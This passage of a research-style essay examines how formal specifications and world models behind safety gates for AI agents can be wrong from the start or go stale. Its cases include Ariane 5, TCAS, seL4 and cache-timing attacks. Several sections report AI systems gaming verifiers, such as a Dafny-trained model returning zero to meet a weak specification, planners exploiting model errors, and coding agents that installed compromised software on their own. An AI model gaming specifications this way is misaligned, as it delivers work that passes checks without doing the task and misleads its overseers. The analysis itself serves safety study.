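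They then compared these safe regions with the real table. Over successive versions of ACAS X, the comparison grew to hundreds of billions of states and produced billions of counterexamples, which are states outside the safe region for the advice the table gave. These counts don't give a failure rate. The states are points on a grid, so their number depends on how fine the grid is, and many of them may hardly ever occur in flight. Later advice can also keep a pilot safe after bad advice, and the group extended its analysis to account for this.

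The counterexamples show that optimising over a plausible model had left some unsafe advice in the table from the beginning. But nobody had proved the table safe, so this isn't a case of a verified system turning out to be unsafe. The group was working with the developers, who could use the results while still revising the design. The proof itself does not cover an intruder that turns or changes its rate of climb during the encounter.

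### Bugs in three verified systems

In *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017) reviewed and tested three research software systems, IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, to count where errors lie. A distributed system runs on several computers that have to stay in agreement even when messages go missing or machines crash. The builders of all three had published machine-checked proofs, but the researchers found 16 bugs, some of which crashed servers or gave clients wrong results.

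The bugs can be grouped quite neatly by the parts of Jackson's formula $W,S\vdash R$, where facts about the world ($W$) and the behaviour of the machine ($S$) together entail the requirement ($R$).

| Where the bug lay | Number | Part of the formula at fault |
|---|---|---|
| Code that connects the verified program to the network, the disk and the operating system | 11 | $W$: the proof assumed behaviour that this code did not deliver |
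| Specification | 3 | $R$: a program could meet it and still not do what users needed |
| Verification tools | 2 | $\vdash$: the tools could not be relied on to check the proof |
| The verified protocols themselves | 0 | None |

The study found no errors in the protocols, which are the hardest part of such systems to get right, so the proofs were effective where they applied. Most of the bugs came from false assumptions about the surrounding software, which belong to the world model. For example, a proof might treat sending a message as one simple step, while the real connecting code failed when the message was too large for a network packet. The specification accounts for only three of the bugs. Together, these two groups make up 14 of the 16 bugs, all caused by premises that had never been true or requirements that had never been sufficient.

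These proportions come from three academic prototypes that few people had used for real work. Years of use might have exposed the faults in the connecting code earlier, since a crash is easy to notice. A gap in a specification can be harder to see, because the program still does what the specification requires.

### Proved systems that held up

Line 14 of the Paris Métro has run without drivers since October 1998. Matra Transport developed the line's safety-critical software with the B method, in which engineers start with an abstract specification, add detail in steps, and prove at each step that the more detailed version still satisfies the one before. Lecomte, Servat and Pouzancre (2007), in *Formal Methods in Safety-Critical Railway Systems*, report over 110,000 lines of B and 86,000 lines of program code generated from them. After the proofs were complete, neither testing nor service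 revealed any bugs, and the software was still at version 1.0 in 2007.

This is impressive, even though it comes from people who make their living from the B method. The proofs did not cover whether the top-level specification was right, so the engineers had to establish that through safety analysis and testing. It helped that a metro is a small, well-controlled environment, where the operator can ensure that many of the software's assumptions about its surroundings hold. Line 14 has its own tunnels, and platform-edge doors keep passengers off the track.

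The other well-known success is seL4, an operating system kernel whose developers proved that its code meets its specification. It keeps programs on the same computer apart unless the designer has allowed them to communicate. According to *Pre-QED* (Lim, Tu and colleagues, 2026), the kernel took about two person-years to build and twenty to verify, and changes to it require further proof work.

DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, tried seL4 in vehicles under a programme called HACMS (Fisher, Launchbury and Richards, 2017, *The HACMS program*). A red team, a group of experts paid to attack a system, first took over an ordinary quadcopter. Engineers then rebuilt its software with verified components, and the red team could no longer break in. Engineers also converted Boeing's Little Bird, a helicopter that can fly without a pilot, in a similar way. *Formally Verified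 Software in the Real World* (Klein, Andronick and colleagues, 2018) reports that the red team even received full control of the compartment of the helicopter's mission computer that handled a camera. The team could crash that compartment but could not get out of it to interfere with the flight.

The attackers had only weeks, so their failure is weaker evidence than the proof within the proof's own scope. It is useful evidence about what lies outside the proof, because a red team does not have to respect the designers' assumptions. If the specification of isolation had left an easy way through, these attackers were well placed to find it. Neither the attack nor the kernel's proof addressed whether the helicopter would fly sensibly. Like Necula and Lee's rules for the kernel table, the proof covers only what happens inside the computer.

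### Specifications written by AI

AI can now write both specifications and proofs, but it is worse at specifications. In *SWE-Proof*, Ma, Mikek and colleagues (2026) took 500 real problems from the issue trackers of software projects. For each one, they prepared a formal specification, a program and a proof that the program meets the specification. They then tested Anthropic's language model Claude Opus 4.8 on the same problems.

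About a quarter of the model's solutions that passed every test still had a counterexample. With a correct formal specification, the model's success rate rose from 85.0 to 95.1 percent. When it had to write its own specification, it did no better than with none. Only 56 percent of the specifications it wrote passed an audit that searched for flaws.

The faulty specifications usually covered only part of the required behaviour. One of the problems concerns a plotting library that cut off the top of some histograms. The correct specification requires a box that contains every point of the plot and has at least one point on each of its four sides. If a model specified only that the box must contain every point, a program that always returned a box that was far too large would pass with a valid proof.

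Ma and colleagues report that 92 percent of the specifications from unsolved problems failed the audit, against 51 percent from solved ones. These rates must rest on a different sample or a stricter standard than the 56 percent pass rate reported for the audit overall, because the overall failure rate of 44 percent is lower than the rate in either group. We cannot tell from this correlation whether poor specifications caused the model to fail or whether the problems were too hard for it to specify or solve correctly.

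The results concern bug fixes, where there was a known correct repair to compare with. Whoever writes a specification for an AI agent in a hospital or a power grid will have nothing like that to check it against. On the other hand, the figures describe one model working from vague bug reports, and an organisation that builds a gate could have experts review every line of the specification.

Some projects avoid writing specifications. In OSS-Verify, a project by Anthropic and the company Theorem, Claude proves that open-source software libraries do not crash. The statements to prove come from fuzz harnesses, small programs that feed random data to a library to provoke failures. Because many libraries already have fuzz harnesses, the project covered 239 harnesses across 123 libraries, and it found hundreds of bugs.

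Lim and colleagues argue that these statements guarantee less than users may suppose. In an example they constructed, a library lets a program open a block of data, read some of it and close it. The harness opens the block, reads once and closes it, and the proof shows that this never causes a crash for any input up to 64 megabytes. But the library limits each read to the size of the whole block, rather than to the data that remains. If a program reads 40 bytes twice from a block of 64, the second read runs 16 bytes past the end.

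The proof is valid, and the harness accurately describes one use of the library. The harness is inadequate from the start only if "verified" is taken to mean that every proper use is safe. Lim and colleagues built the example themselves, so it shows that such a gap can exist, but not how many of the 123 libraries have one. They propose harnesses that allow every legal sequence of calls, and have published them for 29 libraries. These harnesses make proofs harder, because each proof must cover sequences of any length.

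### How far the record goes

Nobody keeps a register of verified systems with their hours of operation and failures, so we can't work out how often a wrong specification causes a failure, or whether verified systems fail less often than comparable ones without proofs. Chaudron and colleagues acknowledge this problem for BOS. The team combined formal methods with extensive testing, reviews and coding standards, and had no version of BOS built without formal methods for comparison. The same is true of Line 14.

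Published cases are also a selected sample. The analysts of Remote Agent were developing model checkers, so they had good reason to publish a deadlock that showed the value of their work. Companies have little reason to publish an embarrassing mistake in a specification, and some operators may not publish their models at all. The Dutch government, for example, keeps the precise model of BesW secret for reasons of national security. A specification can also be wrong for decades without anyone noticing if the situation it gets wrong never comes up, such as pumps malfunctioning during a storm surge.

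Within these limits, the record contains many specifications that were wrong from the start, but no accident in a physical system that clearly resulted from verifying the system against one. Remote Agent failed in code that nobody had checked. People found the errors in the barrier's documents and in the ACAS X table by comparing them with a second, independent description, and most of the bugs in the distributed systems were at the interfaces between verified and unverified code. The builders of a new gate should therefore expect some errors in its specification and world model on the day they switch it on. If the gate later approves something harmful, they will need to know what was true on that day before they can blame a change in the world.

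## Have correct specifications become wrong when the world changed?

The vehicle with worn brakes was an invented example. In a real case of staleness, the assumption must once have been true, and a later change must have made it false. Many well-known failures don't meet both conditions. Most of those that do involve systems that nobody had formally verified, but they are still relevant because a proof would have needed the same assumption.

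### Ariane 5

On 4 June 1996 the first Ariane 5, a European rocket, veered off course and broke up 39 seconds after the command to ignite its main engine. The rocket had two identical units for measuring its movement, one active and one on standby. Their software came almost unchanged from Ariane 4. The Ariane 501 Inquiry Board's *ARIANE 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996) traced the loss to the part of the software used to align the units before launch.

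This part calculated a number that depends on the rocket's horizontal velocity, then converted it from a 64-bit format to a 16-bit integer, which can't be larger than 32,767. Nearly 37 seconds after the ignition command, the number became too large and the conversion failed. The specification required a unit to shut down after any error of this kind, so the standby unit shut down, and the active unit did the same about a twentieth of a second later. According to the Ariane 501 Inquiry Board, the main computer then read diagnostic data from the active unit as flight data. It swung the nozzles as far as they would go to correct a deviation that had not happened.

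The project had looked for errors of this kind and found seven variables that could cause one. The programmers protected only four, to keep the computer's workload under 80 percent, and reasoned that the other three were either physically limited or had a large safety margin. This was true of horizontal velocity, one of the three, on Ariane 4, because the rocket's path in the first 40 seconds could not push the number over the limit, but Ariane 5 builds up horizontal velocity five times as fast.

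The case passes the test, with two reservations. First, the designers had never fully worked out which values the number could take after lift-off, so their assumption about Ariane 4 was correct but poorly supported. Second, people moved the software to a new rocket, where the assumption was wrong from the start, whereas the brakes became outdated in their original setting. It still seems fair to call the assumption stale, because the software's good record on Ariane 4 was a large part of why the project trusted it.

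The alignment program also kept running after lift-off because of a requirement that no longer served its purpose. More than ten years earlier, engineers had wanted to be able to restart an interrupted Ariane 4 countdown without waiting 45 minutes for a new alignment. They used this feature once, in 1989. Ariane 5 had a different launch sequence and did not need the feature, but the project kept it so that the two rockets would have the same software.

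Nobody had formally verified the software. To prove that the conversion never fails, an engineer would have needed an upper limit on horizontal velocity. A proof using the Ariane 4 limit would have been valid, and the rocket would still have been lost. But the limit would have been listed as a premise, so a reviewer could have compared it with the new trajectory. The source code included no explanation of why the variable was unprotected, and the partners had agreed to leave the Ariane 5 trajectory out of the unit's requirements. The Board concluded that a ground test with simulated data for that trajectory would have exposed the fault.

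### The collision avoidance system TCAS II

TCAS II, the older system that ACAS X is meant to succeed, has a formal specification that changed several times. Leveson, Heimdahl and colleagues (1992) used TCAS II in *Requirements Specification for Process-Control Systems* to show that engineers could write formal requirements for a complex industrial system. They had to reconstruct the requirements from existing pseudocode. Leveson (1998) recalls in *Designing a Requirements Specification Language for Reactive Systems* that the US Federal Aviation Administration and the industry committee responsible for TCAS II liked the notation and adopted it for the official specification.

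The formal specification was about 400 pages long, according to the University of Washington's *TCAS specification*, which describes the version that researchers there analysed. That version dated from March 1993, and the aviation authority had already replaced it. A formal specification defines exactly what advice the system gives, but it does not prove that two aircraft that follow the advice will miss each other.

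Some revisions corrected rules that had been wrong from the start. In July 2002, two aircraft collided over Überlingen in southern Germany, killing 71 people. TCAS II had told one crew to climb and the other to descend, but the first crew followed an air traffic controller's instruction to descend. The system could reverse its advice in some conflicts of this kind, but its rules did not trigger a reversal in this one. Version 7.1 improved those rules. The world had not changed in this respect, because pilots had always been able to disobey the system.

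Another revision, Version 7.0, did respond to a change in how far apart controllers keep aircraft. Above about 30,000 feet, early versions warned crews about converging traffic within 1,200 feet of their altitude. This made sense while controllers kept aircraft at those heights 2,000 feet apart vertically. From 1997, one region after another halved the spacing to 1,000 feet, so two aircraft flying exactly as their controllers intended could set off the warning. Version 7.0 lowered the threshold. The outdated rule produced unnecessary warnings rather than missed ones, although crews who hear too many false warnings may stop taking them seriously.

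Part of the case for ACAS X was similar. The aviation authority expected to let aircraft fly closer together, and the existing rules would then have raised too many alarms. In both cases, the authorities could foresee the problem because they were planning the change themselves.

### Constant-time code and new processors

Cryptographic software offers the clearest examples of formal proofs whose model of the world went out of date. If a program does an extra multiplication whenever a bit of a secret key is 1, anyone who can time the program learns something about the key. Since Paul Kocher described such attacks in 1996, careful programmers have written "constant-time" code, whose running time doesn't depend on secrets. Arranz-Olmos, Barthe and colleagues (2025), in *Let’s DOIT*, list three rules for it:

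- Never let a secret decide which branch the program takes.
- Never use a secret to choose a location in memory.
- Never do arithmetic on a secret with an instruction whose duration depends on the numbers.

A proof that a program obeys these rules needs a leakage model, which defines what an attacker can observe. In the usual model, the attacker sees every memory address that the program uses and the outcome of every branch. Let $\ell(x,k)$ be the list of these observations when the program runs on public input $x$ with secret key $k$. The program is constant-time if

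$$\ell(x,k)=\ell(x,k')\quad\text{for all } x,\ k \text{ and } k'.$$

Jasmin, a programming framework with a verified compiler, includes a checker that enforces this. The checker works on the list $\ell$ and does not measure time, so concluding that equal lists mean equal times requires an assumption about the processor.

In several famous failures of that assumption, the rules were already wrong when they were written. Spectre, which researchers published in 2018, exploits the way processors guess the outcome of a branch and run ahead, leaving traces in memory caches even when the guess is wrong. *Granite* (2026), which proposes a way to verify processors against leakage models, counts Spectre among the attacks that invalidated the traditional assumptions. But mainstream processors had made such guesses since the mid-1990s, and the rules took their present form only between 2004 and 2006,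 so the model omitted behavior that already existed. *SoK* (Brumley, 2026), a survey of constant-time models, describes a looser rule that Intel introduced in 2005. It let a secret determine which location a program accessed within a single cache line, a block of memory that the processor fetches as one piece. Three groups of researchers had already warned against that.

Brumley also describes an older model that failed in much the same way as Ariane's software. It assumed that an attacker learns only which instructions run, not which data they read. This assumption suited smart cards, whose simple processors have no cache and take the same time to read any location. It failed when people moved the code to processors with caches. The model's designers had said it was unlikely to hold on such machines.

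A newer case meets the test more clearly. Processors save time by prefetching, or loading data before a program requests it. Older prefetchers predicted the next address from the addresses the program had already used, so they revealed nothing about a secret that the program never used as an address. Apple's M1 chip, which went on sale in 2020, introduced a prefetcher that also uses the values stored in memory. If a value resembles an address, the prefetcher may load whatever is stored at that address. A secret can therefore affect the cache even when the program obeys all three rules.

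Researchers discovered the new prefetcher by experiment in 2022, but thought that it was activated only by a pattern that is rare in cryptographic code. Chen, Wang and colleagues found in *GoFetch* that almost any program could activate it. To see roughly how their attack works, suppose a program stores $s\oplus x$, where $s$ is a secret, $x$ is an input, and $\oplus$ flips each bit of $s$ for which the corresponding bit of $x$ is 1. The attacker chooses $x$ so that the result looks like an address only if a guess about some bits of $s$ is right. The attacker then times access to the cache to find out whether the prefetcher treated the result as an address, and moves on to the next few bits.

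Chen and colleagues extracted keys from four constant-time implementations, two of older cryptographic methods and two of methods meant to resist quantum computers. The attacker needs to run a program on the same machine, so the maintainers of OpenSSL, one of the targets, replied that the attack was outside their threat model.

Proving these four programs constant-time would have made little difference, because the proof would have used the model that the prefetcher violates. A verified program on an M1 may still keep its key secret. According to the *GoFetch* website, someone has to study each implementation by hand to see whether an attacker can make a key-dependent value look like an address.

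### When equal cycles take unequal time

Constant-time rules control the number of clock cycles a program takes, but an attacker measures seconds. A fixed number of cycles takes a fixed amount of time if every cycle is equally long. Modern processors, however, lower their clock speed when they use too much power, and their power use depends on the data they process, so the same number of cycles can take longer for some data than for other data.

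Wang, Paccagnella and colleagues, in *Hertzbleed*, repeatedly ran the same instructions on registers that contained 16, 32 or 48 ones. The processor alternated between 4.3 and 4.4 GHz and spent more time at the lower speed when there were more ones. They used this effect to attack SIKE, a method for agreeing on a secret key. An attacker can choose an input that makes SIKE produce a zero if one bit of the key has a certain value, and the rest of the calculation is then all zeros too. This makes the processor use less power and finish sooner, which the attacker can detect over a network. Wang and colleagues recovered the full key from Cloudflare's library in 36 hours and from Microsoft's in 89. Both companies patched their libraries.

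It is harder to say when this assumption became false. It was true of processors with a fixed clock speed, but processors had varied their speed for years before anyone reported this attack, so some of the code was probably never safe on the machines it ran on. The limitation is at least explicit in recent proofs. For example, Arranz-Olmos and colleagues assume that secret data do not affect the clock speed.

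### Guarantees for future chips

For a long time, programmers could rely only on manuals and measurements to judge which instructions were safe to use on secret data. *Constant-Time Wasmtime, for Real This Time* (2023) points out that Intel and AMD had never guaranteed that 64-bit multiplication always takes the same time. Testing cannot settle the question, because there are $2^{128}$ pairs of numbers to try.

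Arm in 2020 and Intel in 2022 published lists of instructions whose timing will not depend on their data, including on future chips, if software switches the processor to a special mode. Intel's older processors behave as if the mode were always on. According to Arranz-Olmos and colleagues, an Intel employee confirmed that the mode is mainly there to leave room for future optimisations. The old assumption that timing doesn't depend on data was therefore true of those instructions, but Intel was warning that it might not stay true when the mode is off.

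Arranz-Olmos and colleagues added Intel's list to Jasmin's checker and tried it on Libjade, a library of cryptographic code written in Jasmin. They had to modify some programs before they passed the check. Highly optimised programs lost almost no speed, but simpler ones that rotate the bits of a word became substantially slower. This is about as orderly as the repair of a stale model gets, because Intel stated the new assumption and the checker found the code that relied on the old one.

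The guarantees can change as well. Between December 2021 and December 2024, Arm removed instructions from its list at least six times. The first notable removal came a year after the earliest version Arranz-Olmos and colleagues collected. A program that used only guaranteed instructions in 2020 may therefore have lost its guarantee without being changed. Intel's list stayed the same apart from a clarification, and so did the lists for RISC-V, an open processor design. *Foundations of Hardware-Software Leakage Contracts* (2026) adds that how to express any of these guarantees precisely as a leakage model is still an open question.

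The other way to deal with a stale model is to change the hardware so that the model is true again. In *SecDMP*, Sprengers, Bognar and colleagues (2026) designed a prefetcher that ignores any memory a programmer has marked as secret, and proved that it leaks nothing beyond what the same processor would leak without it. On a research processor, the design added 0.5 percent to the chip's area and slowed programs by 0.36 percent on average. The design can't help people who own an M1, but Sprengers and colleagues report that the problem has spread to several chips from Apple, Intel and Arm, which now contain prefetchers that read data.

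More changes of this kind may follow. *Testing side-channel security of cryptographic implementations against future microarchitectures* (Barthe, Chuengsatiansup and colleagues, 2024) modelled 18 optimisations that chip designers had proposed and tested 25 cryptographic implementations against them. Every implementation would leak some information about its secrets if manufacturers adopted these optimisations.

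Some of the leaks arise from the techniques that protect the code today. For example, a constant-time program writes two values back whether or not it has swapped them, to hide whether a swap took place. One proposed optimisation skips any write that would leave memory unchanged. On a chip that did this, the program would run differently when it had not swapped the values, and an attacker might be able to tell. These results are about proposals rather than products, and only some of the leaks would be enough to recover a key.

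Compilers change too, and a new one may produce machine code that branches on a secret even when the source code does not. Brumley's example is a 2015 Microsoft compiler that did this to code for Curve25519, a widely used cryptographic method. A proof about the source code would not have covered the branch. *Fast, constant-time, correct* (Bernstein, 2025) quotes a 2025 review in which Thomas Pornin expects such failures to become more common.

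### Cryptographic assumptions

A gate may also depend on cryptography to know who sent an order or whether a record is genuine. Suppose its rule is to accept any order with a valid signature from an approved RSA key of at least 1,024 bits. An RSA public key contains a number $N$, the product of two secret primes. If someone learned to factor $N$, they could forge signatures. The gate's mathematics would still be correct, but a valid signature would no longer show who sent the order.

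In 2020 a team factored RSA-250, an 829-bit challenge number. The work took roughly 2,700 core-years. A core-year is one processor core running for a year.

The cost of the best known method for ordinary computers grows roughly as

$$\exp\!\left(1.92\,(\ln N)^{1/3}(\ln\ln N)^{2/3}\right).$$

By this estimate, factoring a 1,024-bit number takes about 200 times as much work as factoring an 829-bit one, or roughly half a million core-years. That is too much for most researchers but probably not for a government or a very large company.

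The US standards agency, NIST, stopped allowing 1,024-bit RSA keys for new signatures after 2013, before anyone had publicly factored a key of that size. Experts could act early because they had a formula for how much computation factoring takes and could extrapolate from it. A gate with a rule fixed in 2005 would still accept these keys.

Some assumptions fail with far less warning. SIKE, the method that *Hertzbleed* attacked, was about ten years old and widely studied. In the summer of 2022, soon after that attack became public, Wouter Castryck and Thomas Decru found a mathematical shortcut that broke it on an ordinary computer.

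Such an assumption can go stale even though a mathematical problem doesn't get easier with time. A gate depends only on the assumption that no attacker both knows a fast method for solving the problem and can run it. As far as anyone can tell, that was true of SIKE for about a decade and then became false. The stronger assumption, that no fast method exists, was wrong from the start.

Support for an assumption can also weaken before the assumption fails. Lattice cryptography is expected to resist quantum computers. Its users assume that nobody knows a fast way, even with a quantum computer, to solve certain problems about regular grids of points in many dimensions.

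ML-KEM and ML-DSA, two standards that NIST published in August 2024, use lattices with extra structure. An algorithm might solve some related lattice problems faster than experts expected without breaking either standard.

The premise behind the two standards would then still hold, but people would have less reason to be sure of it. A gate that treats the premise as either true or false cannot record this change.

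Outsiders may also not know that an assumption has failed, because whoever discovers an attack may keep it secret, either to use it or to give others time to switch to a safer method. A gate's operator therefore can't conclude from the public literature that the gate's cryptography is still sound.

### How often later changes are to blame

None of these cases shows how common staleness is. The count that engineers cite most often comes from *Out of control* (2003), a report by the UK's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE). It examines 34 incidents in which industrial control systems failed, and its analysis is unchanged from the first edition of 1995. FMLink's *HSE publication helps FMs keep control systems safe* gives the share of incidents by primary cause, and the incident counts below are calculated from those shares.

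| Primary cause | Share | Incidents |
|---|---|---|
| Inadequate specification | 44% | 15 |
| Changes after commissioning | 20% | 7 |
| Design and implementation | 15% | 5 |
| Operation and maintenance | 15% | 5 |
| Installation and commissioning | 6% | 2 |

Specifications that were wrong from the start appear to cause about twice as many incidents as "changes after commissioning", but the 20 percent attributed to those changes is neither an upper nor a lower limit on staleness. That category usually covers mistakes people made when modifying the equipment or its software, rather than correct specifications that became wrong because the world changed. A case like the worn brakes might instead come under operation and maintenance, and one like Ariane 5 under specification.

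Seven incidents are also too few for a precise figure. Even if the 34 had been a random sample, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 10 to 37 percent. The sample was not random, and the incidents date from before 1995, when few control systems were connected to networks and hardly any had formal proofs. In 2024, *Avoiding errors when designing safety systems*, in the trade publication IPESearch, still described the study as one of the most cited on functional safety. No newer count with comparable categories seems to have replaced it.

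### How fast the assumptions aged, and who noticed

| Assumption | How long it held | Who noticed, and when | Formally verified? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Horizontal velocity stays within the 16-bit limit | On Ariane 4, throughout; on Ariane 5, not even for one flight | An inquiry board, within seven weeks of the loss | No |
| High-flying aircraft keep 2,000 feet apart vertically | Until authorities halved the spacing, from 1997 | The authorities, beforehand | Formal specification, but no proof of safety |
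| Data leave no trace in the cache unless the program uses them as an address | About 15 years after the rules took shape | Academic researchers, within two years of the chip's release | Yes, for some software that relies on it |
| Clock cycles are equally long whatever the data | Until processors began to adjust their speed to power use | Academic researchers, years later | Yes, for some software that relies on it |
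| Nobody can factor a 1,024-bit RSA key | Decades, but it is no longer safe to rely on | Standards bodies, before anyone had publicly factored one | No; security proofs take it as a premise |
| Nobody knows a fast attack on SIKE | About ten years | Two mathematicians, when they found one | No; security proofs take it as a premise |

No proof checker detected the change in any of these cases. People noticed in time when they were planning the change themselves, as with aircraft spacing, or when they could extrapolate from a steady trend, as with RSA. They noticed late when one organisation made the change and another relied on the assumption. Apple had no duty to ask the people who write cryptographic proofs before it changed its prefetcher, and they learned of the new design only because outsiders investigated the chip.

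## Does an AI agent make a model go out of date faster than ordinary machinery does?

An autopilot or a train controller applies the same rule whenever the same situation comes up, usually in surroundings its operators can manage. An AI agent behind a gate makes its own plans, and it may deal with strangers and any computer on the internet. Some of these differences make a model go stale sooner, while others don't affect its accuracy but make its errors do harm sooner.

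### Searching for the model's mistakes

Suppose a gate approves 1,000 plans for a task, and one of them is dangerous but gets approved because the model is wrong about it. A system that picks an approved plan at random has a 0.1 percent chance of choosing the dangerous one each time, and would need about 693 picks to have a 50 percent chance of choosing it at least once. An AI planner instead ranks the plans and takes the one that looks best. If the model's error makes the dangerous plan look best, the planner picks it every time. If the error is unrelated to the ranking, the planner is no more likely to pick it than the random system.

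The error often affects the ranking, because safer actions tend to take more time or money. If the AI driving the vehicle with worn brakes tries to arrive as early as possible, it will drive as fast as the gate permits, which is about 10.4 m/s for a gap of 16 m. Stopping from that speed takes the whole gap even with new brakes, so any wear makes the gate's approval wrong. A human driver who habitually drives at 8 m/s needs only 13.1 m to stop with the worn brakes, and may never find out that the gate's figure is out of date.

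*SAFER* (2026), a paper on planning for self-driving cars, shows that the model's errors on just two plans, the best one and the chosen one, limit how much a planner can lose. A model can therefore be right about nearly every plan and still lead the planner to choose a very bad one. Maximising also draws the planner towards plans that the model overrates, typically ones that its data don't cover. Decision theorists call a related effect the optimiser's curse.

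*Goodhart in the Planner* (2026) measured the effect on robot tasks, using a program trained on examples of preferences to score plans. Searching harder lowered the robot's true performance on all but one task, but with a perfect scorer it did so on only one. The usual checks did not reveal the problem. One scorer was 88 percent accurate on examples it had not trained on, but its ranking of the planner's proposals had a correlation of only 0.07 with the true ranking.

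A stronger optimiser doesn't always do more damage. *Successive Convexification in Learned World Models for Safe Offline Planning* (2026) compared several planners that used the same learned models. Each planner's predicted reward exceeded its actual reward by nearly the same amount, between 2.05 and 2.19 units at the shortest planning horizon. The paper found no evidence that its combined method, which adds a gradient-based optimiser to random sampling, exploited the model more than sampling alone.

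The theory in *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) helps to explain when the problem is serious. Let $J_T(\pi)$ be the total reward that policy $\pi$ earns if the world behaves as $T$ describes. If $T$ is the real world and $T'$ is the model, the model is exploitable when there are two policies with

$$J_T(\pi)>J_T(\pi')\quad\text{and}\quad J_{T'}(\pi')>J_{T'}(\pi).$$

The model gives the higher score to the policy that is worse in reality. The paper proves that such a pair of policies exists whenever the policies form a continuous range and the model's ranking differs at all from the real one, except when every policy scores the same. This result is less alarming than the paper's title, because the two policies may differ by a negligible amount and a planner may never consider either.

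A second theorem limits the size of the disagreement. Suppose each step earns a reward between 0 and 1, and let $\delta$ be the largest error in the probability that the model gives to any event at the next step. The model and the world cannot disagree about two policies by more than $\varepsilon$ each, as long as the planner looks no further ahead than

$$H=\frac{(1+\varepsilon)+\sqrt{(1-\varepsilon)^2+4\varepsilon/\delta}}{2}$$

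steps. With $\varepsilon=1$ and a model error of 1 percent, this safe horizon is 11 steps. If the world then changes so that the error grows to 4 percent, it falls to 6. A planner that still looks 11 steps ahead has lost the guarantee, while one that looks 5 steps ahead has not.

Optimisation alone doesn't make a model go out of date sooner, because a planner's search doesn't wear out parts such as brakes. It does shorten the time between the model becoming wrong and somebody getting hurt.

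### Meeting the letter of a specification

A model can learn to exploit a weak specification during training in the same way. In *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference*, Tan (2026) trained a language model to write programs in Dafny, a language with a built-in verifier. The model earned most of its reward when the verifier accepted a program. On tasks outside the training set, the average reward rose from 2.2 to 58.1 percent of the maximum.

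Some of that success came from shortcuts. In a task called Cowbell Packing, the specification required only that the answer be zero or more, so the model wrote a program that always returns zero. In another task, the specification contained a function that calculates the right answer, and the model's program called it. Tan examined only five prompts at each stage of training, so we can't tell how much of the rise came from such shortcuts.

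*Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) reports a cleaner measurement, in which a model was trained against a deliberately lenient verifier while an exact verifier separately scored every answer. In every replication, this model scored worse with the exact verifier than a model trained against it.

The problem gets worse if the AI also writes the specification. According to *SpecRL* (2026), an empty specification that passes the verifier can earn more reward than a serious one that fails, unless the designers penalise empty ones. *Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code* (2026) deals with this by auditing the specification and then freezing it. This prevents the AI from weakening the rules, but it also means they aren't updated when the world changes.

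These specifications were inadequate from the start, but training rewards whatever passes, so an AI would presumably learn to exploit a gap that opened later just as readily. As a partial defence, Dalrymple and colleagues suggest writing specifications that an AI can satisfy completely, so that it gains nothing by pushing further. This removes the pressure to score ever higher on the specification, but the AI's task still creates pressure, because the vehicle arrives sooner if it drives at the limit.

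### People adapt to the machine

AI can also make a model go out of date by changing how people behave. Dalrymple and colleagues expect powerful AI to create situations without precedent, so they conclude that developers should assume "distributional shift", meaning that conditions in use will come to differ from those in testing. In their example, an autonomous car does well in a long road test, but the result may no longer hold once human drivers get used to such cars and start to drive more aggressively around them.

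They use the example to argue for world models over tests alone, but a fixed world model has the same weakness. Suppose a gate's model assumes, from years of traffic records, that no driver pulls in less than 15 m ahead. If drivers learn that the car always gives way, they may start pulling in at 10 m. The car's own caution would then have made the assumption false, and nobody could have found this out before launch because drivers had not yet adapted. Economists call a similar problem the Lucas critique, after a 1976 paper by Robert Lucas. A policy that looks right according to a model of past behaviour can fail once people respond to it.

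Ordinary machines change their surroundings too, as Jackson and Lehman both pointed out, so the difference is one of degree. The Paris Métro can limit what passengers do by putting doors between them and the track, but an agent that negotiates prices or answers email deals with people who can respond as they like, and some of them profit from finding its weak spots. A developer can also put millions of copies of an agent into use at once, which a train builder can't do. These differences make the model itself go out of date sooner. Nobody seems to have measured by how much, and the aggressive drivers are a hypothetical case.

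### Systems that nobody modelled

A general agent may also affect systems that the model leaves out. Suppose an agent sends a shop's website a few ordinary requests, each of them permitted: a search, a change of address and a cancelled order. The shop's old database has an undiscovered bug, and this particular sequence wipes the customer records.

A verifier needs only a program and a description of the processor to prove that the program never corrupts its own memory. To prove that an agent never damages anyone else's database, it would need the code of every system the agent's requests might reach, and it would have to rule out every harmful sequence of requests.

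This difficulty arises even within one software project. When building SWE-Proof, Ma and colleagues found it infeasible to verify every function that a bug fix calls, directly or indirectly, and they had no source code for some libraries. So they verified only the new code, described the existing functions with axioms, and tested the axioms on random inputs. Such an axiom can go stale when somebody updates the library.

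The shop's bug was there all along, so a model that ignored it was wrong from the start. But the more outside systems an agent depends on, the more of the model's assumptions can become false. Suppose an agent relies on 100 services, each with a 1 percent chance each month of changing in a way that breaks an assumption. If the changes are independent, there is a 63 percent chance that at least one assumption breaks in any given month.

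Tan recounts that in March 2026 attackers put malicious code into LiteLLM, a tool that many companies use to connect their software to AI models. Several companies' AI coding assistants had broad permission to install software, and they downloaded and ran the altered version on their own. A gate that treated LiteLLM as a safe package would suddenly have become wrong when the attack happened, even though the request looked much the same as before.

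### Faster discovery

Some assumptions hold only until somebody finds a way to break them, as happened with SIKE, a method for agreeing on a secret key. AI makes such discoveries faster. Tan reports that Claude Mythos Preview, a model from Anthropic, found thousands of unknown vulnerabilities across every major operating system and web browser. One had been in the OpenBSD operating system for 27 years. A gate running on OpenBSD could have depended for decades on no attacker knowing of the flaw, and that assumption could have become false as soon as somebody used such a model to look for flaws.

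What other people's AI discovers also shortens the life of assumptions about ordinary machinery. If a flood barrier's computer runs on a vulnerable operating system, the barrier is exposed whether or not an AI controls its doors. Replacing an agent with a simpler program therefore doesn't protect a gate from these discoveries.

### Does a capable planner prove that accurate models are possible?

In response to the worry about complexity, Dalrymple and colleagues argue that if AI becomes powerful enough to be a serious danger, sufficiently accurate world models must be possible. They reason that the most frightening scenarios involve an AI that reliably carries out complicated plans, which no AI could do if the world were too complex to model.

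A mathematical result supports this reply. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves that if an agent can achieve a wide enough range of goals with many steps, its choices must reveal an accurate model of its environment. The model is extracted by offering the agent pairs of incompatible goals and observing which it pursues. In the version in *World Models in Pieces* (Lu, Wu and colleagues, 2026), the agent can aim for exactly $r$ successes in $n$ attempts, or exactly $r+1$. If each of 99 attempts succeeds with probability 0.3, a perfect agent switches from preferring $r+1$ to preferring $r$ when $r$ reaches about 30, and an observer can work out the probability from that switching point.

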